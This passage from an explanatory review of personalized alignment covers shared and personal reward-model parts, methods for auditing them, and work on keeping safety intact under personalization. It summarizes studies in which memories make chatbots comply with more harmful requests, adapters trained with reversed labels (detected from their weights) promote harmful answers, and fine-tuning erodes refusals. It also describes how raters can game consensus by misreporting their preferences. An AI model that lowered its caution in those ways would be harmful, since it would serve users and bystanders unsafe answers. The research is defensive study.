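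Simulated tastes are also easier to detect than real ones. The simulated users in these experiments had clear preferences, and PReF's answers were designed to differ in the relevant traits. Two ordinary chatbot replies may differ mainly in quality, and most people agree on quality. Real people's choices are also noisy, as the earlier study of repeat judgments after three days showed.

The choice of features may matter as much as the choice of users. RBD's basis came from the outputs of a frozen reward model, whereas Barreto and colleagues trained the whole network on comparisons labeled by rater. When they added personal weights to a pooled model's frozen features, it predicted 62.9% of choices, almost the same as the pooled model's 62.6% and far below the full method's 70.5%. The Skywork model may not have represented the traits on which RBD's users disagreed, which would explain why RBD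 found nothing personal. RBD's controls show only that the model represents some traits on which people could disagree.

Shenfeld and colleagues point out that few datasets have several people judging the same pair of answers. PRISM's design prevents this, so they relabeled it. When only one person judges a pair, an unexpected choice could reflect that person's taste or something unusual about the answers. But the lack of overlap can't fully explain RBD's result, because RBD recovered a strong planted taste from PRISM's original pairs. Overlapping judgments probably matter more when a model has to learn its features and its users' tastes at the same time.

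Fitting the weights in a better way might help people who have given only a few answers. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, argue that personal parameters overfit when each user provides little feedback. Their method uses a weighted basis like LoRe's, but it also trains the starting weights. For each training user, it fits the weights to some of the user's comparisons and tests them on others, then adjusts the starting weights and the basis so that the next fit works better. It emphasizes users whose choices are hard to predict.

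Cai and colleagues report that their method predicts better from small amounts of feedback than earlier methods did. It could reduce the losses RBD had with five or ten comparisons per user, but it is less likely to explain why RBD found nothing personal in people who had supplied more than 200 comparisons. To test whether the features caused that failure, researchers would need to retrain the underlying network on comparisons linked to real raters, then check whether each person's own direction predicts their choices better than another person's does.

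## How can one find out what the shared part contains?

In the tests on real users, RBD's population direction accounted for the whole improvement over the Skywork reward model, but that direction is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers. Researchers can compare such a direction with directions for named concepts, break it down with a sparse autoencoder, use it to score thousands of short answers, or remove part of it and see what changes, though all of these methods can give misleading results.

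### Comparing it with named concepts

One can find a direction for a concept such as confidence by having a language model write pairs of answers that differ mainly in how confident they sound. The reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the concept's direction is the average difference between the confident and hesitant answers' lists. The cosine similarity between this direction and a scoring direction is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an open-source library that applies this and other tests to reward models.

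Eldagla and colleagues compared RBD's population direction with 11 concepts, using 941 Community Alignment users. As a baseline, they drew 10,000 random directions; about 95% of such directions would have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. Seven concepts stood out from this baseline. They then removed the component along Skywork's own scoring direction to see what remained beyond the part inherited from that model.

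| Concept | Skywork's direction | Population direction | Population direction without Skywork's component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.252 | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| Helpfulness | 0.494 | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| Fluency | −0.042 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Diversity | 0.408 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| Formatting | 0.362 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Repetition | −0.394 | −0.041 | −0.030 |
| Factuality | 0.457 | 0.035 | 0.023 |

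Only the first five still stood out after the removal. Their cosines were still 79% to 102% of their original values, although the paper's discussion attributes most of the alignment to overlap with Skywork's direction.

Most of the five concern how an answer is written. Factuality, the closest match to accuracy in the 60/40 example, no longer stood out, and the concepts labeled "safety" and "values" never did. This doesn't show that users were indifferent to them, because the answers they compared may rarely have differed in those respects. *What's In My Human Feedback?* similarly distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express.

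The seven matches are also not independent findings. The directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, and by one measure the 11 concepts amounted to only about 3.5 independent directions. Even the best match, confidence, accounts for 0.6% of the population direction's squared length.

A list chosen in advance can also leave out what matters. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to suggest reasons for choosing each of two options, then groups the reasons into named dimensions and fits a direction to each. For chatbot answers, 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Most of what distinguishes two chatbot answers may therefore have no label yet. The method also lets people correct the preferences it infers about them, which can improve its predictions. An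 auditor could similarly ask raters whether a description of the shared part fits them.

### The same concept from two writers

A concept's direction also depends on which model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples for six concepts from identical prompts, then compared the resulting directions. The mean cosine was 0.667. The two directions for creativity were very similar (0.953), but those for repetition were partly opposed (−0.248).

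Random noise doesn't explain the difference, because directions computed from two halves of one model's examples had cosines of at least 0.85 with each other. Both sets of examples for repetition also looked correct on inspection. One model might illustrate repetition by restating a point in new words and the other by copying a sentence, and a reward model could represent these differently.

When the second model wrote the examples, the diversity direction no longer stood out from random directions. So a claim that "the shared part favors diversity" would depend on which model wrote the examples. The researchers recommend reporting which model wrote them or averaging the directions from several models.

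### Breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds features in a model's internal states without being given a list of concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, one for each feature. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in a state, and a decoder rebuilds the state by adding up the directions of the few active features. In the TopK version, only the K strongest features are kept. Training makes the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. Because few features are active at once, many correspond to something recognizable, such as a refusal to help with a crime.

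Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used this tool on reward models trained for safety. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They added up each feature's strength over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), then calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If h⁺ is 300, h⁻ is 100 and C is 100, s is 0.4, which means the feature is more common in chosen answers. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety. In a check on 500 features, it gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time.

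The researchers also tested whether the selected features mattered. They used the features to find the comparisons that most strongly favored safe answers, reversed their labels and trained a new reward model. Its safety score fell substantially while its performance on ordinary chat barely changed, which is better evidence that the features matter than a plausible description alone.

For RBD, Eldagla and colleagues listed the 50 features most aligned with the population direction and the 50 most aligned with Skywork's. The lists shared one feature on PRISM and two on Community Alignment. Two random lists would share 0.15 features on average, so the overlap is small but may be more than chance.

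These lists may depend on the particular autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report a case in which two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights shared 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, the kind used for RBD, were especially sensitive to the starting weights.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that rarely reappeared mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect. As a group, though, these unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activation space each time, even though the individual features differed between runs. An auditor should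 train several autoencoders and interpret only the features that recur.

### Directions that look different but rank alike

RBD's scores correlated with Skywork's for the same answers, at 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment, despite the low feature overlap. The cosines between the two directions were also tiny, at 0.012 and 0.055 respectively.

This can happen because cosine weights every dimension equally, while answers vary much more along some dimensions than others. Suppose answers vary independently along two axes, with a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The scoring directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the second axis hardly affects them. For the same reason, a small cosine with "safety" doesn't prove that a direction's scores are unrelated to safety.

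A more direct test is to remove the population direction's component along Skywork's direction and measure accuracy again. On PRISM, accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. On Community Alignment, it fell from 70.5% to 66.3%, which erased 4.2 points of the population direction's 6.9-point lead over Skywork. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the gain doesn't come from Skywork's direction, but on Community Alignment much of it depended on that component, even though the component made up only 0.3% of the population direction's squared length.

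This removal is easy to interpret because the final score is a simple weighted sum. Inside the network, a part's contribution to the score can be very different from the effect of changing it. Nadaf measured both for 64 parts of Skywork, calculating the contribution by multiplying a part's output by the scoring direction. To measure the effect, Nadaf replaced the part's output on the chosen answer with its output on the rejected one.

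The two measures had an average rank correlation of −0.256. In one example, the last layers contributed most, but swapping a part of the first layer had by far the largest effect, since every later layer builds on it. The experiment used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, a list of the largest contributors does not reliably show which parts a reward model depends on.

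### Scoring every one-word answer

One can also look at what the model scores highly, without examining its internal numbers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models often disagreed, and most gave higher scores to more common words.

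The team also compared the models' rankings of about 7,500 people, things and concepts with rankings by visitors to a voting website. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models' average rank for the same entry was 6,591. The visitors were not a representative sample. The researchers suggest that training models to avoid harmful content may have taught them not to mention some groups at all. If a shared part had this bias, it would affect every user.

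Such preferences need not come from the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Meta's Llama favored words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", more than those built on Google's Gemma, which favored words about relationships, such as "love". They then trained reward models from both bases on the same comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap largely closed, but models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both.

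An auditor could score one-word answers with RBD's population direction in the same way. Fitting the shared part on two base models, using the same comparisons, would help show which preferences came from the raters. A preference that appears with only one of the models probably came from that model's training text.

### What changes with other people

A shared part should also stay much the same when refitted. Eldagla and colleagues refitted RBD under several conditions and compared the population directions.

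| What differed between the fits | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 0.9999 | – |
| Division into training and test data | 0.865 | – |
| Which half of the users | 0.372 | 0.924 |
| Dataset (PRISM or Community Alignment) | 0.033 | 0.610 |

The near-perfect match across starting points required long training. After 1,500 steps instead of 10,000, the average cosine was only 0.82, although accuracy was almost the same.

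Directions fitted separately to two halves of the users were quite different but ranked answers almost identically. The direction fitted to one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own direction. It is therefore better to interpret the ranking than the direction, and an auditor should trust a concept match only if it appears in both halves.

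But this kind of stability is not evidence of consensus. If the 60/40 population were split in half at random, each half would also be about 60/40, so both would produce nearly the same average, with the same slight preference for bluntness.

Transfer to another dataset is a harder test. The population direction from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, which is better than chance but worse than Skywork's 63.6%, and much worse than the 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. If PRISM's direction represented what people generally want, it should have predicted other people's choices better.

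The two datasets differ in their questions and answers as well as their raters, so the result doesn't prove that the two populations have different values. But it does mean there isn't enough evidence to call either direction a general human consensus. At most, each describes what one set of raters preferred among particular answers to particular questions. Finding out whether the people or the questions caused the failure would require both populations to judge the same pairs.

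### Reading an adapter from its weights

When the shared part belongs to the policy, it may be an adapter, and an auditor can examine its weights without running the model. The auditor must first check that the adapter matches the model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked six public adapters listed for Llama 3.1 and excluded two, including one built for an older Llama. An adapter used with the wrong model changes behavior in a way that resembles noise.

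LoRA weights have the same ambiguity as a reward basis, since many different pairs of thin matrices have the same product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each product to a standard form before giving it to a classifier. The classifier could then identify an adapter's purpose and predict its performance.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether weights reveal harmful training, using 38 adapters for one 3-billion-parameter model. Some adapters came from ordinary training on good answers. Others came from DPO with the labels reversed, which taught the model to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. A classifier using the size, shape and direction of each adapter's changes perfectly separated the normal adapters from the reversed-label ones, and also distinguished the two kinds of reversed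 training.

The perfect scores are limited evidence because each test had only two to five adapters of each kind. None of the normal adapters had been trained with DPO, so the classifier may partly have detected the training method. When Paul tested it on adapters made by inserting directions from the model's internal states, it rated every one healthier than every DPO adapter. Adapters made this way also caused the model to write nonsense, so it isn't clear how the classifier would handle working adapters made by other methods.

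Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, while normal adapters complied with 11.2%. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's rating had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the rate of harmful compliance, mostly because the rating separated normal adapters from altered ones.

A classifier like this can recognize only the kinds of training it has seen. An auditor could train a reference adapter on each group's choices and check whether the shared adapter resembles one of them much more than the others. But the weights alone cannot show whether the groups agree.

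### An audit in nine steps

Eldagla and colleagues tested new individuals and a new dataset, but they did not break their results down by group. A full audit also needs comparisons between groups. Before starting, the auditor should state which value the shared part is thought to hold, which groups are thought to share it, and whether "shared" means an average or common ground.

1. Check that every adapter matches its base model and that the training answers differed in the value. If they hardly differed, the raters' choices cannot support the claim.
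2. Set the personal part to zero and predict new choices. The claim is in trouble if the shared part does no better than the base reward model or a fit to randomly shuffled labels.
3. Refit the shared part with different starting points, training data and random halves of the raters, then compare how the fits rank the same answers. Large changes mean there is no stable result to interpret.
4. Refit it to the same comparisons on another base model. If the value disappears or reverses, it probably didn't come from the raters.
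5. Look for the value using concept examples from several language models and features that recur across autoencoders. Then edit answers to change only that quality and score them again. It counts against the claim if the sign depends on who wrote the examples, or if the edits don't change the score as expected.
6. For each group, measure how often the shared part predicts choices between answers that differ mainly in the value. Accuracy at or below 50% in any group counts against common ground. Repeat labels can show whether the group's disagreement is persistent.
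7. Change the population mix by giving each group in turn 20%, 50% and 80% of the total weight, and refit. If the preferred answer changes, the result depends on who is in the majority.
8. Leave out one whole group at a time, refit, and predict that group's choices. This extends the earlier test in which Bakker and colleagues left individuals' opinions out of the input. If the shared part predicts a group's choices only when that group is in the training data, the other groups' agreement doesn't extend to it.
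9. Test the shared part on new questions, and have different populations judge the same answers. If it does worse than the base reward model, as PRISM's direction did on Community Alignment, the claim is too broad.

In the 60/40 example, the population average has weights of 2 for accuracy, 0.2 for bluntness and 0.6 for warmth. Bluntness fails step 6 because the smaller group picks the blunter of two otherwise equal replies 27% of the time. It also fails step 7 because the average ranks the blunt reply above the plain one when the larger group has 60% of the weight, but the order reverses when that share falls below 55%. In step 8, leaving out the smaller group changes the weights to 2, 1 and 1, which rank that group's least favorite reply first.

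Accuracy passes all three steps, with a weight of 2 in every mix. Warmth is not common ground, but changing the mix never reverses its weight, which stays positive in every mix that includes the larger group. Step 6 reveals the difference because the smaller group chooses at random between warm and cool replies that are otherwise equal, which gives a result of 50%.

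## Do shared values survive when a policy is personalized?

An auditor can test the shared part of a policy by itself, but users only see it combined with a personal part. The policy could therefore pass the audit and still give some people less accurate or less safe answers once a developer personalizes it.

### Separate weights, combined behavior

A personal preference can outweigh a shared value even when the weight on that value stays the same. In the 60/40 example, both groups give accuracy a weight of 2, but a policy serving the larger group picks the blunt reply over the more accurate plain one. An auditor would find that the accuracy weight had not changed but the answers had become slightly less accurate.

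In a policy, the two parts also mix inside the network. If a layer has frozen weights W and an adapter adds BA, the layer turns an input x into Wx + BAx. The next layer receives only the sum, so the adapter changes the input to that layer's frozen weights. At the end of the network, the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 100%, so raising one word's score lowers the probability of the others. Suppose the frozen weights score the start of a refusal 2 points above the start of an answer. If these are the only options, the refusal has an 88% chance. If an adapter trained for helpfulness adds 3 points to answering, the refusal's chance falls to 27%, although no shared weight has changed.

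Personal information in the input can have the same effect. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) compared chatbots' responses to harmful requests with and without memories of a user's everyday conversations. GPT-4o gave harmful responses 14.5% of the time without memories and 24.5% to 29.3% of the time with them, depending on the memory system. The rate rose for all five models tested. It rose mainly when the memories concerned the same subject as the request, which suggests that harmless context made the request look legitimate.

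### Eight methods, three levels of disagreement

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting people's choices on three datasets. A pair of answers counts as contested if any user disagrees with the others, and as highly contested if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority.

| Dataset | Users | Contested | Highly contested | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
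| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

P-SOUPS is an extreme case because its simulated users were given opposite preferences about expertise, level of detail and style. The next table shows accuracy with the most training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
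| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| One model trained on pooled choices | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| The same, with a user ID before the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| A separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned user embeddings, as in P-RLHF | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| VPL: an encoder summarizes the user's choices | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO: a module trained to learn from a few examples | 51% | 81% | 59% |
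| A language model shown three of the user's past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |

The choice of method mattered far more on P-SOUPS than for the five real people, where the best method beat the untrained baseline by only 3 points. On P-SOUPS, sharing parameters beat training separate models only when there was a lot of data. With 1,000 training samples, separate models reached 74% and the P-RLHF version 55%. With 10,000, the P-RLHF version led by 83% to 79%.

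One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, the P-RLHF version 57% and a separate model 71%. For the other seven users, the P-RLHF version averaged 88% and separate models 82%. Sharing parameters therefore raised average accuracy for the seven by 6 points but lowered accuracy for the dissenter by 14, even though the P-RLHF version had a personal part for each user. GPO did best for the dissenter, at 81%, but did worse than chance for two of the others.

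GPO also adapted best to new PersonalLLM users. With 30 comparisons it reached 83%, close to the 85% of separate models trained on the full data, while fine-tuning the pooled model on the same 30 comparisons gave 71%. But these users were simulated, and 30 comparisons from a real person would probably be less informative.

### What the extra training cost

Dong and colleagues measured side effects by taking a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, training it further on each dataset, and testing it on RewardBench. Each cell gives accuracy on safety, then reasoning. Before the extra training, the model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning.

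| Further training | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 70%, 58% | 83%, 75% | 87%, 83% |
| Pooled, with user ID | 70%, 54% | 83%, 75% | 93%, 83% |
| Separate model for each user | 82%, 77% | 88%, 83% | 93%, 84% |

Dong and colleagues call the losses a "personalization tax" and put them at up to 20%. But the pooled model, which has no personal part, lost more than the separate models on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, it learned nothing useful about anyone's preferences and still lost 22 points on safety. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on unsuitable data, perhaps made worse by contradictory labels, rather than from fitting individuals. These scores are for reward models, so they don't measure how safely a policy trained with those models would respond.

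### Better prediction, similar responses

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models that predict choices better also lead to better responses. The study kept one policy for everyone and used each user's reward model to steer it during generation. At each step, the method adds a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each likely next word and picks the word with the highest total.

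They first checked whether this combined score ranked the answer a user had chosen above the one the user had rejected, a measure they call policy accuracy. On Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy (Kendall's τ) was 0.31 for the smallest policy and below 0.1 for the two larger ones. A τ of 0.31 means the two measures put about 65% of pairs of methods in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. None of the personalized reward models predicted choices on PRISM as well as a pooled one, which fits the null result for Reward Basis Decomposition. Rezk and colleagues also could not reproduce LoRe's published gains from its released code.

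They then compared the policy's output with text that users had written. In this test, which they call Pref-LaMP, the policy reads the abstract of a researcher's paper and writes a title. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter policy, with word overlap measured by ROUGE-1.

| Method | Choices predicted | Overlap with the author's own title |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
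| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Similar examples from the same author in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Reward models that differed by more than 30 points in accuracy led to almost equally good titles. Across all reward-based methods, the correlation between accuracy and overlap was slightly negative for every size of policy. Putting examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model for policies with 3 billion parameters or more, but not for smaller ones. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had helped to write higher than the policy's unguided titles 99.9% of the time, so a reward model's scores for its own results are close to worthless as evidence.

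Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personal taste, though. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar subject, so a model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract. That would explain how a model with no information about the author got 85%. The study also covers only steering a model while it writes, and training a separate policy for each user might work better.

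### Do the facts stay the same?

Factual accuracy is a good test case because almost everyone wants it. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) reports that when models had to take a user's preferences into account, even the strongest of the 14 tested got wrong 5% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Smaller models could get more than 20% of them wrong.

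*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy varied when a 4-billion-parameter model answered the same questions for simulated users from different social groups. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, accuracy averaged 76.7% but was 71.4% for the worst-served group. Stating the user's preferred style in the prompt could lower accuracy more. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 47.7% to 32.8%.

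The training method has eight copies of the model answer the same question for users from different groups, with up to four rounds of feedback. Each answer earns a reward for being correct and for suiting the user, minus a penalty for how far its correctness is from the average across groups. The training objective also gives extra weight to groups with low rewards. The table compares this method with a simpler remedy, which is to write an answer without user information and then restyle it.

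| AIME25, with preferred style stated | Correct | Correct for the worst-served group | Suits the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.8% | 26.7% | 69.1% |
| Answer first, then restyle | 48.2% | 42.3% | 18.0% |
| TriAlign | 46.7% | 43.3% | 69.9% |

Restyling preserved the facts but lost most of the personalization, while TriAlign preserved both. GPT-4o supplied the preferences and judged how well the outputs matched them, so it is not yet known whether real users would agree.

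### How ordinary adapter training weakens safety

Training an adapter on harmless data can make a policy less safe. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for Llama-2-chat-7B on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. Before training, the model gave no harmful responses to a set of harmful requests. Afterwards, it responded harmfully to 23.7% of them with a rank-16 adapter and 31.7% with a rank-32 adapter.

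Li and colleagues looked for the cause with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. Probes trained on the original model could recognize harmful requests followed by safe responses. On the model with an adapter, their accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. This shows that the internal features had moved, although a newly trained probe might still find them. The training objective does nothing to protect the weights involved in safe behavior, and Li and colleagues argue that training on harmless prompts disturbs those weights because such prompts also activate them.

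### Blocking some directions in advance

SaLoRA prevents an adapter from writing along the directions that matter most for safe responses. It has four steps:

1. Run the original model on about 300 harmful requests with safe responses and record each layer's outputs.
2. Find the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs in each layer, and collect them in a matrix U.
3. Build a fixed filter, C = I − UUᵀ, which removes anything along those directions. If the only protected direction were the first axis, the filter would turn an adapter's output of (3, 4) into (0, 4).
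4. Put the filter after the adapter, so that the layer adds CBAx instead of BAx, and train only A and B.

The filter makes training harder, so SaLoRA also uses examples of the new task to choose better starting values for A and B. Without these starting values, SaLoRA learned the task less well than ordinary LoRA.

With SaLoRA, the rate of harmful responses after training on Alpaca fell to 3.5% and 4.4% for the two ranks. In a separate test on commonsense questions, SaLoRA was 2 to 4 points more accurate than ordinary LoRA. It added about nine minutes to a three-hour training run and doubled the adapter's storage. However, SaLoRA cannot guarantee that behavior stays the same, because its filter controls only the adapter's output in each layer. Later frozen layers still receive altered inputs and can turn them into changes along protected directions.

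### Correcting an adapter afterwards

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) corrects an adapter after training. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and finds the main input and output directions of the difference. It then splits the adapter's update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and its outputs lie along those directions.

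The method leaves the block that matches on both sides unchanged and multiplies each other block by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is that block's energy divided by the sum of the matching block's energy and 5% of the total energy. Suppose the matching block has 10% of the energy, two others have 20% each and the last has 50%. The denominator is then 15% of the total, so the 20% blocks keep 43% of their size and the 50% block keeps 23%. If the matching block had most of the energy, the others would shrink much less. Finally, the method compresses the result to the adapter's original rank.

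To test this, they trained adapters on data with 5% unsafe examples, because they had found that purely harmless data had inconsistent effects. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model failed to refuse, followed by its score for following instructions.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7%, 73.6 | 2.5%, 76.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6%, 83.0 | 48.9%, 84.4 |
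| SaLoRA | 40.6%, 81.6 | 54.6%, 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7%, 79.2 | 1.4%, 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models. It lowered instruction-following by 3.8 points on Llama but did not lower it on Gemma. SaLoRA did much worse than in its original tests, but the training data included unsafe examples and only 64 safety samples were available to build its filter. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which doesn't show whether the other responses were harmful.

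*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) challenges the idea behind both methods. It finds that updates from harmful and helpful training overlap strongly, and concludes that filtering out safety-related directions also suppresses general learning. CSULoRA's small performance loss on Gemma suggests this needn't be a serious problem in practice. Still, the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version includes everything that training changed, such as tone and formatting. Comparing CSULoRA with an adapter shrunk evenly in all directions would show whether the chosen directions matter. Both methods also preserve whatever the developer trained into the model, whether or not users agree with it.

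### Safety policies with switches

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) treats safety rules as adjustable. A separate network takes descriptions of safety policies, on subjects such as privacy, misinformation and violence, and generates an adapter for the main model. The deployer can switch off any policy by withholding its description from this network. The network is trained on responses that the main model wrote with and without each policy in its prompt, so it learns how each policy changes the responses. Eight policies allow 256 combinations, and this design covers them all without training a separate model for each.

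With every policy on, 97.6% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses were safe, compared with 80.0% for the original model and 93.6% when the policies were in the prompt. Producing a response took about 580 tokens, compared with 2,080 when the policies were in the prompt.

Switching off some policies can affect others. In one experiment with three policies, the researchers switched off two and measured how often the model still reasoned about the third. Ideally this rate would stay the same, but it changed by between 3% and 34%, sometimes upward. Putting the policies in the prompt or training separate models caused similar or larger side effects. Switching off a policy also doesn't always change the responses, because the original model already refuses some kinds of request.

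### Which values should stay fixed?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a person's age, gender or occupation should not affect their access to answers that are widely accepted as correct, especially in health care and education. This is hard to dispute for mathematics, but elsewhere the line between correct answers and value judgments is less clear. For example, one of their four "objective" tests measures social stereotyping, which involves value judgments.

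The main safety argument for fixed rules is that harmful answers can hurt people other than the user, and a personal part doesn't record what those people want. The memory experiments by Guo and colleagues add a practical reason, since a policy that adjusts its caution to the user may mistakenly become less cautious.

Supporters of adjustable rules reply that safety depends on the person. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that the rules a service must follow can vary with a user's location and age. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, argues that uniform standards miss individual sensitivities. A horror film may be a bad suggestion for someone with a history of trauma, and a restaurant without halal food may be a bad one for an observant Muslim. *CASTLE* (2026) found that student profiles raised the average safety scores of every model in its comparison, which suggests that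 personal information can help. This is compatible with the results from Guo and colleagues, because a profile can reveal that an answer is unsuitable for a particular student even if a memory makes a harmful request look innocent. Dong and colleagues also raise a question of legitimacy, since a fairly small group of researchers and organizations currently decides what everyone's model should value.

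Much of this disagreement disappears if personalization can only add restrictions. In the film and restaurant examples, some users need extra caution and nobody needs less. It is harder to decide whether a user or deployer may remove a restriction, as Compliance2LoRA allows. The answer depends on how the fixed minimum is chosen. If the minimum includes only the restrictions that every group wants, one permissive group can remove a protection for everybody. Including every restriction that any group wants avoids this, but then each group has to accept all the others' taboos.

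## How can the separation be manipulated?

If one permissive group can remove a protection for everybody, its members can do so by falsely reporting that they object to it. Any shared part learned from people's choices has the same problem, because a preference placed there shapes the answers every user gets, including users who have never labeled anything. A company might want the shared part to favor answers that mention its products. Someone else might want to keep a value out of it. A seller of fake cures, for example, would benefit if accuracy were treated as an individual preference, since a personalized model might then stop correcting customers who seem not to care about accuracy.

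The easiest kind of manipulation depends on how the developer defines consensus:

| Definition | To move a preference in | To keep one out |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | Add labels or exaggerate support | Add labels or exaggerate opposition |
| Common ground | Make every group appear to support it | Make one group appear indifferent |
| Cross-group agreement | Fake support from both sides | Withdraw support on one side |

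Common ground is therefore hard to enlarge but easy to shrink.

### Exaggeration, averages and medians

Suppose five raters weight bluntness at −1, −1, 0.5, 1 and 1. The shared part uses the average, 0.1, which slightly favors blunt answers. If one of the raters who dislike bluntness reports −3 instead of −1, the average falls to −0.3 and the shared part penalizes bluntness.

Raters can exaggerate their preferences even though they submit choices rather than weights. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a weight of −1 picks the gentler of two otherwise equal replies 73% of the time, and someone with −3 picks it 95% of the time. A rater can therefore exaggerate by picking the gentler reply more often than their real preference would lead them to. If they always pick it, only a penalty on large weights stops their fitted weight from falling without limit.

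Pooling everyone's comparisons limits the damage one rater can do, because each rater supplies only a fifth of the votes. Pooled training would learn a weight of 0.10 if every rater were honest. One rater who always picked the gentler reply could lower it to −0.12, but no further.

A median resists exaggeration better. The median of the honest weights is 0.5, and it stays there whether the rater reports −1, −3 or −300. The rater could move it only by reporting a weight above 0.5, which would raise it. But the median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, and it isn't a consensus. In the 60/40 example, the median weights are (2, 1, 1), which are exactly the majority's preferences.

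### Lying about second choices

Raters can also gain by misreporting how they rank answers that have little chance of winning. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this incentive can arise under the Borda count, the ranking that pooled training produces. An and Du (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that collecting feedback is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that give people a reason to be honest.

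The three replies in the 60/40 example show how this works. The table gives the share of comparisons each reply wins, assuming everyone's labels always follow the ranking they report.

| Labels | Plain | Blunt | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| The smaller group claims to prefer warm to plain | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| The larger group also claims to prefer plain to warm | 50% | 60% | 40% |

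With honest labels, the blunt reply wins, and the smaller group scores it 0.9. If that group pretends the warm reply is its favorite, the warm reply wins, and the group's honest score for it is 1.6. The larger group can respond by ranking the warm reply last, which makes the blunt reply win again.

The same answer now wins as with honest labels, but both groups' labels misstate how much they like warmth. A model fitted to each group would estimate that the smaller group likes warmth more than the larger one does, when the opposite is true. Strategic labels can therefore corrupt the personal part even when they don't change which answer wins.

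### What honesty costs

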